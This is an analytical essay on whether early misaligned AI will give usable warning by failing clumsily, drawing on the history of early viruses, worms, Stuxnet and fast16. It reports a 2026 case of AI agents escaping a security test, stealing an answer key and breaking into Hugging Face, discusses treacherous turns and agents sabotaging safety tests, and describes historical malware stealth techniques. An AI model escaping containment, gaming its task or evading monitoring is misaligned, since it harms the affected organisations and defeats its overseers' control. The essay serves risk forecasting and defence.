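# Will early misaligned AI fail clumsily? The evidence from early malware

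## The question, the terms and the argument in four premises

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about how the first AI systems with harmful aims will fail. Some expect these systems to fail early and visibly, through amateurish mistakes, giving everyone else time to prepare. They most often cite the first generation of computer viruses and worms as a precedent. In the usual account, these self-copying programs caused considerable trouble in the 1980s, and people in computing learned from them how to defend themselves before more serious attackers appeared.

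The comparison came back into use in the summer of 2026. In July, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into the network of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, called it the most consequential hack since the Morris worm, which a Cornell graduate student released in November 1988 (Nextgov, *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm*, 2026). In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier asked how the two events differed, given that the worm was also an experiment that escaped the lab. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, develops the comparison most fully. It argues that society should treat such accidents as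 a gift, so long as investigators can work out what happened, because the 1988 accident led institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks.

These writers draw different conclusions from the same precedent. Joyce discussed how much AI will change the way defenders think about infrastructure. Schneier asked why nobody is charging OpenAI under the statute used to convict the worm's author. The think tank wants rapid-response teams in place before malicious groups release their own agents. None of them claims that misaligned AI will generally reveal itself in time. That stronger claim depends on several premises, each of which could be false on its own.

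### Terms

Malware is software that acts against the interests of the owner of the machine it runs on, such as a free game that quietly deletes its user's files. The definition doesn't depend on the author's motives, so it includes the worm Robert Morris released in 1988, even though he seems to have wanted only to measure the size of the network.

A virus is code that copies itself into other programs and runs when they run. For example, an infected word processor might copy the virus into a spreadsheet program each time someone opens the word processor. A worm is a program that runs by itself and copies itself from machine to machine, as the Morris worm did. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) makes the same distinction and defends it, because reporters were calling the Morris worm a virus and some programmers also preferred that name. The first programs called worms, at Xerox's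 research centre in Palo Alto, did useful work, so these programmers thought of worms as non-destructive. Spafford argued that the name should depend on how a program spreads, since outsiders often cannot judge its intent or even its effect.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker in. The Morris worm used one in finger, a service that gave out information about a machine's users. Finger read a line of text without checking its length, so an overlong line overwrote neighbouring memory and changed what the program did next. A patch is a software change that removes such a flaw, in this case by checking the line's length, and it protects only the machines whose owners install it.

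An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a computer, to carry out a task over many steps. An agent told to fix a bug, for instance, reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by this ability to act directly on other systems.

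Misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. "Aims" means only that the system's behaviour keeps heading towards some result, and implies nothing about what goes on inside it. A small example is an agent that is supposed to solve a security puzzle but steals the answer key instead. This happened in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI's statement (2026) described its models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test.

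The term "misaligned" covers a wide range of behavior. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on what happens when AI developers hand their own research over to AI, already applies it to agents that tried to hack government websites and outside companies. The paper's main concern is a far more serious case, in which a misaligned agent sabotages safety tests so that the next, more capable system is also misaligned. People disagree about how far evidence from agents that cheat at puzzles applies to agents that sabotage safety tests, and part of the argument below depends on the answer.

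Malware and misaligned AI also differ in where the harmful aim comes from. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists misuse, misalignment and structural risks as common categories of AI risk. Misuse means that a person uses a tool for a harmful end, and structural risks arise from the way many systems and institutions interact. Early malware is closest to misuse, because a person wrote it for a purpose, even when its effects went well beyond what that person wanted. A misaligned AI's aim comes from training without anyone specifying it, and the developer may learn of it only from the system's behaviour.

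A threat class is a kind of threat with many possible members. Self-copying programs that spread over networks form a threat class, and the Morris worm is one member. A warning shot is a visible, limited failure that shows a larger danger while there is still time to act, even if nobody does. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) applied the phrase to the July break-in, and cited experts who expected freely downloadable models to be capable of the same within months.

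### What counts as a clumsy failure

A clumsy failure is an attempt that its own errors expose or stop before it does most of the harm it could have done. One way to check is to imagine the same attempt without the error. If it would have continued unnoticed or got much further, the failure was clumsy. For example, a worm meant to steal passwords might copy itself so often that every machine becomes very slow. This failure is clumsy because, with the copying rate set properly, the machines would have stayed usable and their owners would not have suspected anything.

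Several things besides clumsiness can produce similar headlines. A weak attack, for example, can achieve little even if it contains no mistakes. A virus that travels only on floppy disks between computers of one make will spread slowly however well its author wrote it. Weakness is a limit on what the attacker could have done at the time, while clumsiness is a failure to do as much as that limit allowed. The distinction matters for forecasting because better technology removes weakness but may not remove clumsiness.

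A harmless attack is one that does no damage because its author intended none. A program that reaches every machine in an office and prints a joke, for example, has succeeded. It shows that its route works, but anyone who counts it as a failure will tend to expect the next program that takes the same route to fail too.

The most misleading case is an attack found by luck. Suppose an administrator opens a log for an unrelated reason and notices a stranger's login. The attacker made no error that an ordinary defender would have caught, and without the coincidence the attack would have continued. Other attacks like it have probably gone undetected, so this case should make us less confident that attackers fail clumsily, even though in retrospect it looks like a clumsy failure because it was discovered.

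Real cases are usually harder to classify. An error often leaves a trace, but whether and when anyone looks at it depends on chance. Applying the phrase "harm it could have done" also requires judgement, especially when an agent gains wide access and uses it for something trivial. Such restraint is closer to harmlessness than to clumsiness, even if the agent made other mistakes.

### The argument

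With these terms, the expectation that early misaligned AI will fail usefully becomes an argument with four premises:

1. The first members of a threat class act before they are able to succeed.
2. People see the resulting failures and trace them to their cause.
3. Observers recognise a threat class, and do not put the failure down as a one-off.
4. Defenders apply the lessons before abler attackers arrive.

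Therefore early misaligned AI will give usable warning, where "usable" means that defenders can still turn the warning into better defences.

The argument needs all four premises to hold, so its conclusion is less certain than any one of them. If, for illustration, each premise has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Someone who finds each premise likely may therefore still have to conclude that the warning will probably not work.

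The argument requires only a few early attempts to fail in public, not all of them. If each attempt has a 5% chance of failing visibly, then the chance of at least one visible failure among fifty independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the attempts are independent. Early viruses came from many people who made different mistakes, whereas fifty runs of one AI model share the same training and may well share the same tendencies. If they do, fifty attempts provide little more information than one.

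An early member of the class that succeeds at its first try, or that waits until it can succeed, would count against the first premise. For AI, the dispute is between the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while weak and turns on its overseers once it can win, and the sordid stumble, in which an AI reveals its bad values before it can hide them. Ability is also relative to the defence. An inept attack can succeed against people who have never thought about attacks, so the premise depends partly on how prepared the first victims are.

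The second premise requires people both to notice the damage and to trace it to the right cause. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had driven the intrusion from start to finish, but the company did not then know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI identified the agents as its own models. The tracing was quick, but it depended on the agents having an owner who investigated and came forward. An agent run by criminals, or one that had copied itself out of its developer's reach, would have had no such owner.

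Recognition is harder to test, because the narrow explanation of an incident is often true. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* urged readers to keep the Hugging Face break-in in proportion, because the testers had deliberately switched off the guardrails to measure the most the models could do. Bengio and colleagues read such behaviour more broadly, and count current systems' tendency to undermine human control among the early warnings of losing control altogether. Both readings fit a single incident, so the test is whether the behaviour recurs without the special condition. If it does, and observers had meanwhile attributed the first case to that condition, the third premise has failed. It also fails if observers generalise to the wrong class of incident. Someone who takes the July break-in as a lesson about hackers using AI will buy different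 defences from someone who takes it as a lesson about misaligned AI.

An organisation can see a warning sign and still fail to recognise it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue.

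The fourth premise is about a race between defenders and abler attackers, so it could fail because defenders are too slow or because attackers improve too fast. Defenders may know the lesson and not apply it. Spafford expected programmers to keep using the unsafe input routines behind the flaw in finger, and to introduce new flaws with them as memories of the worm faded. Defenders may also apply the lesson too slowly. The Foundation for American Innovation, though optimistic about accidents, estimates that the institution-building that followed 1988 ended in about 2005, and it doubts that AI will allow that much time. As for attackers, Bengio and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, which suggests that outsiders could do by one summer what was done inside a leading laboratory the summer before.

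If a premise is false, nobody should count on misaligned AI's clumsiness to provide warning. Warning can still come from other sources, such as deliberate testing or developers reading a model's written reasoning.

### What one historical case can support

A historical analogy is good at supplying mechanisms, and we can check whether each part of a mechanism has a counterpart in the new case. People noticed the Morris worm because it kept reinfecting the same machines, and the extra copies used up processing power that other people needed. OpenAI reported that its models used a substantial amount of computing power to find a way to the open internet. That could reveal a misaligned model as the overloaded machines revealed the worm, but only if somebody is watching the computing bill and finds the figure odd.

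A single historical case can also show that something is possible. One accident prompted the founding of a national computer emergency team, so institutions do sometimes learn from accidents. Similarly, one well-documented program that did its work and stayed hidden for years would show that attackers do not always give themselves away.

The early malware case cannot give us a probability. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a rate from very few trials, gives (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. With no cases, the estimated chance that a threat class will give usable warning is 1/2. If we generously count early malware as one success in one trial, the estimate for the next threat class rises only to 2/3. Even that small increase assumes that somebody chose the case without regard to its outcome. If people cite the 1988 worm because it was so visible, they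 would have had some visible case to cite whether such failures were common or rare, and the estimate should stay at 1/2.

Eichin and Rochlis, who had studied the worm at MIT, insisted on calling it a virus, and to make the biological analogy fit they had to treat the whole internet, rather than a single machine, as the infected host. Spafford objected that maintaining such an analogy can take considerable effort, and that the original science is usually more complicated than the people borrowing from it imagine. The same caution applies to reasoning from malware to AI. Any adjustment to the comparison, such as treating a training process as an author or a developer's test network as the early internet, is an assumption about AI that the malware record does not support.

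Studying the whole record of early malware from the 1970s to the 2000s, rather than only the Morris worm, helps with part of this. It provides more mechanisms to examine and includes programs that failed in ways the worm did not, or did not fail. But these programs all belong to one threat class and were written by people, so even a thousand viruses count as one case for predicting how a new kind of attacker will behave.

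## What made early viruses and worms visible

The self-copying programs written before 1989 are a test of the first two premises, that early attempts fail and that people notice the failures and find the cause. A program's discovery supports these premises only if an error in the program led to it, and not if the author wanted people to notice the program or someone found it by chance.

The engineers who ran the Xerox worms published an account of their worst night, and several groups analyzed the Morris worm's code line by line. Much of what people repeat about the other early programs is less well documented, so those programs deserve less weight as evidence.

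### Programs that announced themselves

In the early 1970s, Creeper moved between machines on the ARPANET, the US research network that grew into the internet. Wikipedia's *Creeper (program)* quotes a 2005 passage from the *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing* that calls it the world's first computer virus, although by the definition above it was a worm. People remember it for printing a message on terminals that dared the reader to catch it. Its source code has not surfaced, so nobody can check it for mistakes, but the message made it visible whether or not it had any.

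Elk Cloner, a virus for Apple II home computers, spread on floppy disks. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* dates it to 1981 and describes it as the notable exception among the first viruses, most of which never spread beyond a small group of users. It displayed a short poem at intervals, so in this case too, the virus's author made it visible on purpose.

Both programs reached other people's machines and showed a message, apparently as their authors intended, so the attacks were harmless but not clumsy. We can't infer from them how well an author who wanted to hide would have managed it.

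The earliest recorded attempt at self-copying code seems to have worked, which counts slightly against the first premise. The physicist Gregory Benford told Spafford that he had written and launched the code at the Livermore laboratory around 1970, and that it succeeded with surprising ease. But this is one man's recollection from decades later, and he wasn't attacking anyone.

### The night the Xerox worm got loose

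*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a clear case of an error exposing a program. Shoch and Hupp's Xerox laboratory in Palo Alto had more than 100 networked computers, many of which did nothing at night except test their own memory. A worm consisted of segments that each ran on a different idle machine and reported regularly to the others. If one segment stopped reporting, the rest found another idle machine and loaded a copy of the program onto it.

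One evening the researchers left a small worm running whose only task was to keep itself running. They returned in the morning to find dozens of machines crashed, some of them behind locked doors. When they restarted one, the worm loaded its program onto it and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy of the program had been corrupted while moving between machines and could no longer start properly. The worm's surviving segments received no signal from the new one, so they searched for another machine to replace it, which then crashed too.

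The researchers shut the worm down by broadcasting a special packet that ordered every segment to stop. They had built in this emergency escape because they vaguely worried that something like this might happen. About 100 dead machines were left around the building.

A single corrupted copy would have disabled only one machine, but the rule for replacing lost segments loaded the faulty program onto one new machine after another. Shoch and Hupp found other ways this rule could fail. For instance, if someone unplugged the link in the middle of a network cable, the segments on each side would treat those on the other side as lost and start replacements, leaving too many segments once the link was restored.

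The cause was easy to trace because the people who found the dead machines had written the program. They then made the segments exchange more information and added a "worm watcher", a monitoring program that could shut down a worm that grew too large. After that, the worms ran without trouble, in one case for more than a month.

### Two outbreaks of 1987

The Christmas Tree EXEC reached users of IBM mainframes in December 1987 as an electronic Christmas card. When someone ran the program, it drew a tree on the screen and mailed copies of itself to that person's correspondents. The traffic brought down IBM's worldwide network and BITNET, which linked universities. Specialists usually class the program as a Trojan horse with a copying mechanism rather than a true worm, because a person had to run each copy for it to spread.

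The display in this case worked as bait. Users expected a card and got one, so nothing on the screen suggested a problem. The volume of mail exposed the program, since every recipient could pass it on to many others and nothing limited the total. This unlimited spread was a bad error if its author meant to send a greeting round a circle of friends, but a success if the aim was to attack the network.

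The Jerusalem virus, found in Israel the same year, fits the first premise better if the usual account of it is right. Its author meant it to spread quietly and delete programs on any Friday the 13th. By that account, the virus could not detect its own earlier infections in one common type of program file. It added itself to the file again each time the program ran, until the file no longer fitted into memory. Users noticed their programs growing and their machines slowing down, and so found the virus before its first destructive date.

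### How the Morris worm spread and hid

Robert Morris released his worm at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on 2 November 1988. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, gives the fullest account of his plan. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security with a program that would spread widely, use little computing time and attract no attention. He was a student at Cornell but launched it from a machine at MIT to disguise its origin. Spafford was more cautious about the motive because Morris never explained himself in public. He reports, however, that trial evidence left little doubt that Morris had written the worm to spread and to be hard to detect.

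The worm could enter a machine through the flaw in finger described earlier. It could also use sendmail, the program that delivered mail on most of these machines. Sendmail had a testing option that let a sender address a message to a set of commands instead of a person, and many suppliers and administrators had left it switched on. The worm also exploited lists of trusted machines, whose users could log in without a password, and it guessed passwords. It tried variations on each user's name, then a list of 432 words, then the machine's spelling dictionary. *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) reports that some sites lost more than half their passwords this way.

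Once inside, the worm sent a 99-line program, which the target machine compiled and ran. This program then fetched the worm's main body from the machine that had sent it. The main body existed only in versions for VAX computers and Sun 3 workstations, so most other machines on the network were safe.

*With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) lists the steps the worm took to avoid detection. It ran under the name "sh", the name of an ordinary command interpreter, so a long list of its processes would not have surprised most administrators. It erased the record of how it was started. It read its files into memory and deleted them from the disk, and it prevented the system from saving a snapshot of its memory if it crashed. About every three minutes it replaced itself with a fresh copy under a new process number, so no single copy seemed to run for long. It also scrambled the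 text inside the program, which briefly delayed the people analysing it.

These measures covered most of the places an administrator of the time would have looked: the list of running programs, the disk and the record of processor use.

### The check for existing copies

Several copies on one machine would slow it down and draw attention, so each new copy was supposed to check whether another was already running. It tried to connect to a preset port, a numbered channel for network connections, on its own machine. If an older copy responded, the two exchanged random numbers to decide which would quit.

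Morris saw that an administrator could defeat this arrangement by writing a harmless decoy that answered on the same port and made new copies quit. According to the Second Circuit, he therefore had the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". In the code that analysts recovered, each new copy instead had a one-in-seven chance, decided at random, of skipping the check. Copies that skipped it also took no part in later checks, so they ran until someone killed them or the machine shut down. Spafford called such copies "immortal" and thought they were probably the main cause of the overload.

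Other faults in the same check let more copies survive. Eichin and Rochlis found that if several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds of each other, they all looked for an older copy and found none. They then all tried to become the copy that answered later arrivals, but only one could, and the rest kept running with no later coin toss able to stop them. Copies also survived on slow machines, because the exchange of numbers timed out. An overloaded machine therefore kept more copies running, which slowed it further.

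A copy that lost the toss still collected the names of machines and accounts to attack, then tried the obvious passwords and ten words from its list before it quit. Seeley adds in *A Tour of the Worm* that new copies inherited no record of which machines their parents had infected, so they kept attacking the machines they had come from.

### What the numbers show

Spafford reports that a machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 attempts to infect it through finger between midnight and 7.30 a.m. on 3 November, or about one every two minutes. All came from machines at Cornell. If every attempt had succeeded, the expected number of permanent copies would have been about 32 (225 ÷ 7), even if the rest of the check had worked perfectly.

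The first permanent copy would have come early. The chance that at least one of n arrivals is permanent is 1 − (6/7)^n, which is about 54% after five arrivals and 95% after twenty. At Chicago's rate, twenty arrivals took forty minutes.

Morris had counted on restarts to clear out extra copies. The Second Circuit notes that people typically shut a machine down every week or two, which also killed the worm. To build up no more than five permanent copies in a week, a machine could receive at most 35 arrivals, or five a day. The Chicago machine was receiving attempts at a rate of 720 a day, about 144 times as many.

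The idea behind the rule was sound, but the exception was too frequent. With an exception of one in a thousand, the Chicago rate would have produced about five permanent copies a week, and a copy would still have slipped past a decoy about every 33 hours. In practice both would have happened less often, because fewer copies would have launched fewer attacks.

Seeley recorded the load average, roughly the number of programs using the processor or waiting for it, on the main computer science machine at the University of Utah. On an ordinary evening the load was between 0.5 and 2, and users would notice that the machine was slow at a load of 5. The load reached 5 about half an hour after infection and 16 after 72 minutes. Five minutes later, the machine hit its limit of 100 programs ready to run and became unusable. An administrator killed the worms, but new ones arrived, and the load later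 reached 37 while he was still killing them.

Spafford's chronology, citing Seeley, gives a load average of 100 for Utah, compared with a normal figure below 10. In Seeley's own log, the highest load average is 37, and 100 is the limit on the number of programs. The load rose at least tenfold on either set of figures.

The Utah log also suggests that the one-in-seven rule was not the only cause of the buildup. If only one copy in seven became permanent, about 700 copies would have had to arrive in 77 minutes, or nine a minute, to fill a table of 100 programs with permanent copies. Some of the 100 were surely ordinary programs, or compilers that the worm had started. Many of the others were probably copies that had lost the toss but not yet quit, or had escaped it through the timing faults. This is an inference from the rates, but it fits the analysis by Eichin and Rochlis, who blamed the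 whole checking mechanism.

The figures for the whole network are less reliable. The usual estimate is that the worm affected 3,000 to 6,000 of about 60,000 machines, or 5% to 10%. According to Eichin and Rochlis, the higher figure came from MIT staff, who told a television crew that perhaps 10% of the institute's 2,000 machines had the worm. This was "a pure guess", and reporters applied the percentage to the entire internet.

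### What people noticed, and when

Administrators at Stanford found the worm at about 9 p.m., four hours after its release. At Berkeley, Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley noticed an unusual load soon after 10 p.m. and had worked out two of the ways it spread before midnight. At about 2:30 a.m., a message to a mailing list warned that the network was under attack.

Elsewhere, people misread the symptom. At the MIT Media Lab, Pascal Chesnais took the worm for "a local runaway program", killed the processes and went out to dinner. Only afterwards did he realise that it was arriving by mail. Spafford found his machines at Purdue overloaded at 7.30 the next morning, assumed that a recurring hardware fault had returned and asked for a restart. Even experts could see the damage without knowing its cause. They found the cause mainly because so many sites had the same trouble at once and could compare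 notes.

By the morning of 4 November, teams at MIT and Berkeley had reconstructed the program. The code contained no signature, but the next day's *New York Times* named Morris after a reporter had confirmed the name with at least two sources. Morris had noticed that his worm was spreading too fast, and he and a friend at Harvard had sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it. A clogged mail system delayed their message for more than a day.

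The second premise held for the Morris worm. People saw the failure within hours, and within three days they knew how the worm worked and who had written it.

### Errors that did not expose the worm

The worm contained many other mistakes, and it is useful to ask what each of them revealed.

| Error | Effect | What it revealed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| The reporting routine used the wrong kind of connection | A one-byte message intended for a machine at Berkeley never left | Nothing, until analysts read the code |
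| The attack on finger had no version for Sun machines | Finger crashed on those machines instead of letting the worm in | A crash file |
| The worm opened telnet (remote login) connections and dropped them at once | Many machines logged an error | The time of early attacks, for anyone who read the log |
| Clean-up failed if compiling took over 30 seconds | One Utah machine collected 86 sets of leftover files in 5.5 hours | Strange files, on machines already swamped |
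| Routine names stayed in the program | Analysts could guess what each part did | Nothing, until someone captured a copy |

About one copy in fifteen tried to run the reporting routine. Spafford thought the routine might have been meant to track the worm's progress or to cast suspicion on Berkeley. Even a working report would have been of limited use to Morris, because his worm had no equivalent of the Xerox stop packet and he couldn't stop it once it was released.

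The code also had smaller careless mistakes, though none of them alerted anyone on the night of 2 November. It called some routines with the wrong number of arguments, often didn't check whether an operation had worked, and included sections that could never run.

Eichin and Rochlis report that Cornell's mail logs showed someone testing the sendmail attack from 19 October, two weeks before the worm's release. The tests left unusual messages but raised no general alarm. They note that administrators rarely read such logs and that many systems deleted them automatically.

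### How long the worm might have stayed hidden

If the check had allowed exceptions much less often and had no timing faults, each infected machine would have carried about one copy of the worm. We can only infer how long such a worm would have gone unnoticed.

Some evidence suggests that early worms could run for weeks without disturbing users. The Xerox worms did so once their creators had them under control, although everyone in the building knew about them. Stray copies of the Morris worm were still trying to infect machines in early December 1988, a month after the outbreak, when administrators everywhere knew what to look for. The owners of the machines running those copies had presumably not noticed them.

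Other evidence suggests that a quiet worm would have been noticed sooner. It would still have left failed connections in the logs of machines it could not enter. The University of Pennsylvania had no vulnerable machines, yet its logs later showed 210 attempts in twelve hours. Professionals ran most of the machines on the internet in 1988, and only one of them had to be curious enough to investigate. If the owners of 3,000 infected machines each had only a one-in-10,000 chance of looking closely on a given day, one of them would have looked about every three days. That person might still have taken the worm for a local fault, as Chesnais did.

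A reasonable guess is that discovery would have taken between a few days and a few weeks, instead of the four or five hours it actually took. It would then have depended more on luck than on any large mistake by Morris.

### One bad rule and general incompetence

The Morris worm meets the definition of a clumsy failure, since it would have gone unnoticed for longer without the copying error. It is an odd example, however, because the overload that exposed the worm also caused nearly all the harm. The worm contained no instructions to damage anything, so a version without the error would have been harder to notice and, unless Morris had added something destructive, less harmful.

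The Morris worm also gives the first premise only partial support. Morris broke into thousands of machines and had thought about concealment in some detail. His worm nearly did what he wanted, but one mechanism had a badly chosen number and some timing faults. A generally incompetent author would probably fail again in some new way, whereas Morris could have fixed most of the problem by changing a seven to a thousand and testing the mechanism on a busy machine.

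The fatal error, unlike the harmless ones, affected something that people were already watching. In 1988 hardly anyone read the logs, but everyone at a terminal noticed when the machine slowed down. Because the worm copied itself, a small mistake in the copying rate grew with every generation until nobody could overlook it. The same thing happened with the Xerox worm and the Christmas card, and by the usual account with the Jerusalem virus. A program that makes few or no copies of itself can contain just as many mistakes without any of them growing this way. The early record therefore gives much more reason to expect a misaligned AI to be exposed if its errors multiply and use up something people monitor than if it is merely careless.

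## Malware that stayed hidden, and the bias it puts in the record

We know about the Morris worm, the Xerox worm and the Christmas card because people noticed them. A program that ran unnoticed until the owner scrapped the machine would have left no record. This is the main objection to the second premise, that people see early failures and trace them to their cause. If we know conspicuous failures best, a count of known programs overstates how clumsy early attackers were and how often people caught them.

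The objection matters only if quiet attacks happened, and several did. Two well-documented ones date from 1986, two years before Morris released his worm.

### Brain and the Berkeley intruder

The Register's *First DOS-based malware celebrates silver jubilee* (2011) dates Brain, the first virus for PCs running the DOS operating system, to January 1986. Basit and Amjad Alvi, two brothers with a computer business in Lahore, wrote it. Brain put its own code in a floppy disk's boot sector, the part a computer reads first when it starts from that disk, and moved the original boot sector elsewhere. It then stayed in memory and infected other floppies used on the same machine.

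Brain intercepted requests to read the boot sector, so anyone who inspected it on an infected machine saw the original. Computer Knowledge's *Chapter 7 (c) Brain* calls it the first "stealth" virus for this reason. Yet Brain also changed the disk's label to "(c) Brain", and a common version contained the name, address and telephone number of the brothers' business.

According to BuzzFeed News, Amjad Alvi left a disk infected with the Brain virus at a hospital in Quetta in the autumn of 1986 and got his first call about the virus two years later. Others may have noticed it earlier without phoning him. The Juggernaut's *How Two Pakistani Brothers Created the World’s First PC Virus* describes how Peter Scheidler, a systems engineer at the *Journal-Bulletin*, a US newspaper, examined Brain after a colleague lost some data. Several days later, he decided that the virus had not caused the loss.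 An unrelated fault therefore seems to have brought the virus to his attention.

Brain is a mixed case, since its authors hid the code but also signed it. It does show that in 1986 two people running a small business could write malware that successfully hid itself.

The other case involved a person breaking into computers, with no self-copying program. In August 1986, the books of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California were off by 75 cents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring*. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who worked there, investigated. Someone had added a user account without a billing address, so the laboratory's home-made accounting program couldn't balance the books (Stoll, 1988, *Stalking the Wily Hacker*). Stoll and his colleagues let the intruder carry on and printed out his sessions for ten months, so their record covers his successes as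 well as his failures, which is rare.

The intruder tried to enter about 450 computers, most of them at military sites and defence contractors, and got into more than 30. He used only known methods: common account names, default passwords and flaws that other people had already described. But he was careful. He disconnected if he saw a system manager logged in, searched email for hints that anyone suspected him, and switched off accounting where he could. On one machine he created an account and left it alone for six months before using it. A contractor's telephone records later showed that he had started many months before Berkeley noticed him.

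Only five sites, or 1–2% by Stoll's estimate, contacted Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory (LBL) to report an attempted break-in. Several military bases had noticed intruders on their telephone lines but had not bothered to trace them. Stoll writes of the intruder that "almost nobody except LBL detected him". It looked to the intruder as if nearly everyone had caught him, because the sites that Stoll's team warned usually locked him out at once.

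The intruder failed clumsily at Berkeley by setting up an account badly, but went unnoticed at most of the other sites with the same modest skills.

### Sabotage programs from the 2000s

The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet computer virus much older than once thought* notes that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have written it. *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (Kaspersky, 2011) credits its discovery in 2010 to Sergey Ulasen, who then worked for a small Belarusian antivirus company.

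By then an earlier version had been in circulation since at least November 2007, when someone submitted a copy to a public scanning service. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes how it worked. It could wait about 30 days for the plant to reach a steady state before recording 21 seconds of normal readings. It then replayed these to the operators while it closed valves in six of the plant module's 18 groups of centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) points out that such an attack could damage many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operator suspicious.

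Stuxnet 0.5 spread only through project files for the Siemens software used to program the controllers at Natanz. The 2009 and 2010 versions also spread through network shares, USB sticks and flaws in Windows. They reached computers outside the plant and crashed them, which led to the worm's discovery, according to Kim Zetter in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*.

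The damage was visible for months before anyone found the cause. Zetter's book *Countdown to Zero Day* describes how international inspectors visiting Natanz in January 2010 saw centrifuges failing at an unprecedented rate, which apparently puzzled the Iranian technicians too. Five months later, while troubleshooting computers in Iran that kept rebooting, the Belarusian company found the malicious files on one of them.

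Symantec's researchers identified Stuxnet version 0.5 only in February 2013, some time after Stuxnet was first found. McDonald and colleagues add that other versions existed and nobody has recovered them.

A program called fast16 stayed hidden for much longer. The dates inside its files point to the summer of 2005, and SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) gave the first public analysis of it in April 2026. Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) found that it tampered with engineering simulations of high-explosive detonations. Once the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre, a density that uranium reaches only when an implosion bomb compresses it, the program lowered the pressure figures, so that a working design could look like a failure. It copied itself to other computers on the same network, so repeating a calculation on one of them would give the same wrong answer. It did not install itself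 on any machine with one of 18 security products. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers it almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States.

The first public hint of fast16 came in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the National Security Agency. One file listed drivers that the agency's operators might find on a target machine, and the entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". That October, someone uploaded a copy of fast16 to VirusTotal, a site that runs suspicious files through many antivirus engines. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found it there in 2019, but failed for years to work out what it did. Zetter reports that Guerrero-Saade and his colleague Vitaly Kamluk eventually used AI to decipher it. Even then, only one antivirus engine flagged the main file, and without much confidence.

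The victims may have noticed that something was wrong. Symantec's researchers think the malware's developers added support for an older version of the simulation software after they had covered a newer one. If so, the engineers may have gone back to the old version because they blamed the new one for their odd results. This is an inference from the order of the code, but it resembles what happened in 1988, when administrators first blamed faulty hardware for the Morris worm's effects.

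SentinelOne says that fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years. Zetter's dating, which makes the two programs roughly contemporary, is more convincing because Stuxnet's developers registered its control servers in November 2005 and the worm was inside Iran by the autumn of 2007.

| Case | In use from | Discovered | Lag | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1986 | By about 1988 | Up to 2 years | Its own message; at one newspaper, an unrelated data loss |
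| Berkeley intruder | Many months before August 1986 | August 1986 | Many months | A 75-cent accounting error |
| Stuxnet, any version | Late 2007 | June 2010 | About 2.5 years | Crashing computers |
| Stuxnet 0.5 | Late 2007 | February 2013 | Just over 5 years | Clues in the later versions |
| fast16 | About 2005 | 2019, and deciphered by 2026 | About 14 years, then up to 7 more | A leaked list and a search through old samples |

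For comparison, administrators found the Morris worm after four hours. The table understates how long malware can hide because it can only include programs that somebody eventually found. If another program from 2005 is still hidden, it has gone undetected for 21 years and is missing from the table.

### How far the record could mislead

Suppose that a share c of all early programs were clumsy and the rest were well hidden. Let p be the chance that people discover a clumsy program and q the chance that they discover a hidden one. Then the share of discovered programs that are clumsy is:

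observed clumsy share = c·p / (c·p + (1 − c)·q)

Suppose half of all programs are clumsy (c = 0.5), and people discover 90% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the hidden ones (p = 0.9, q = 0.1). Clumsy programs then make up 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%, of those discovered. Someone who counted the known programs would conclude that nearly all programs are clumsy, when only half are.

These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But we can also use the formula to work back from the share of known programs that are clumsy to the true share, and for that we need only the ratio of p to q. If 90% of known programs are clumsy and both kinds are equally easy to discover, the true share is also 90%. If hidden programs are a third as likely as clumsy ones to be discovered, the true share is 75%, and if they are a thirtieth as likely, it is 23%. We can't tell from the record alone which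 of these is right.

The value of q also depends on when someone counts. A historian writing in 2009 would not have known about Stuxnet or fast16, although both had already been used.

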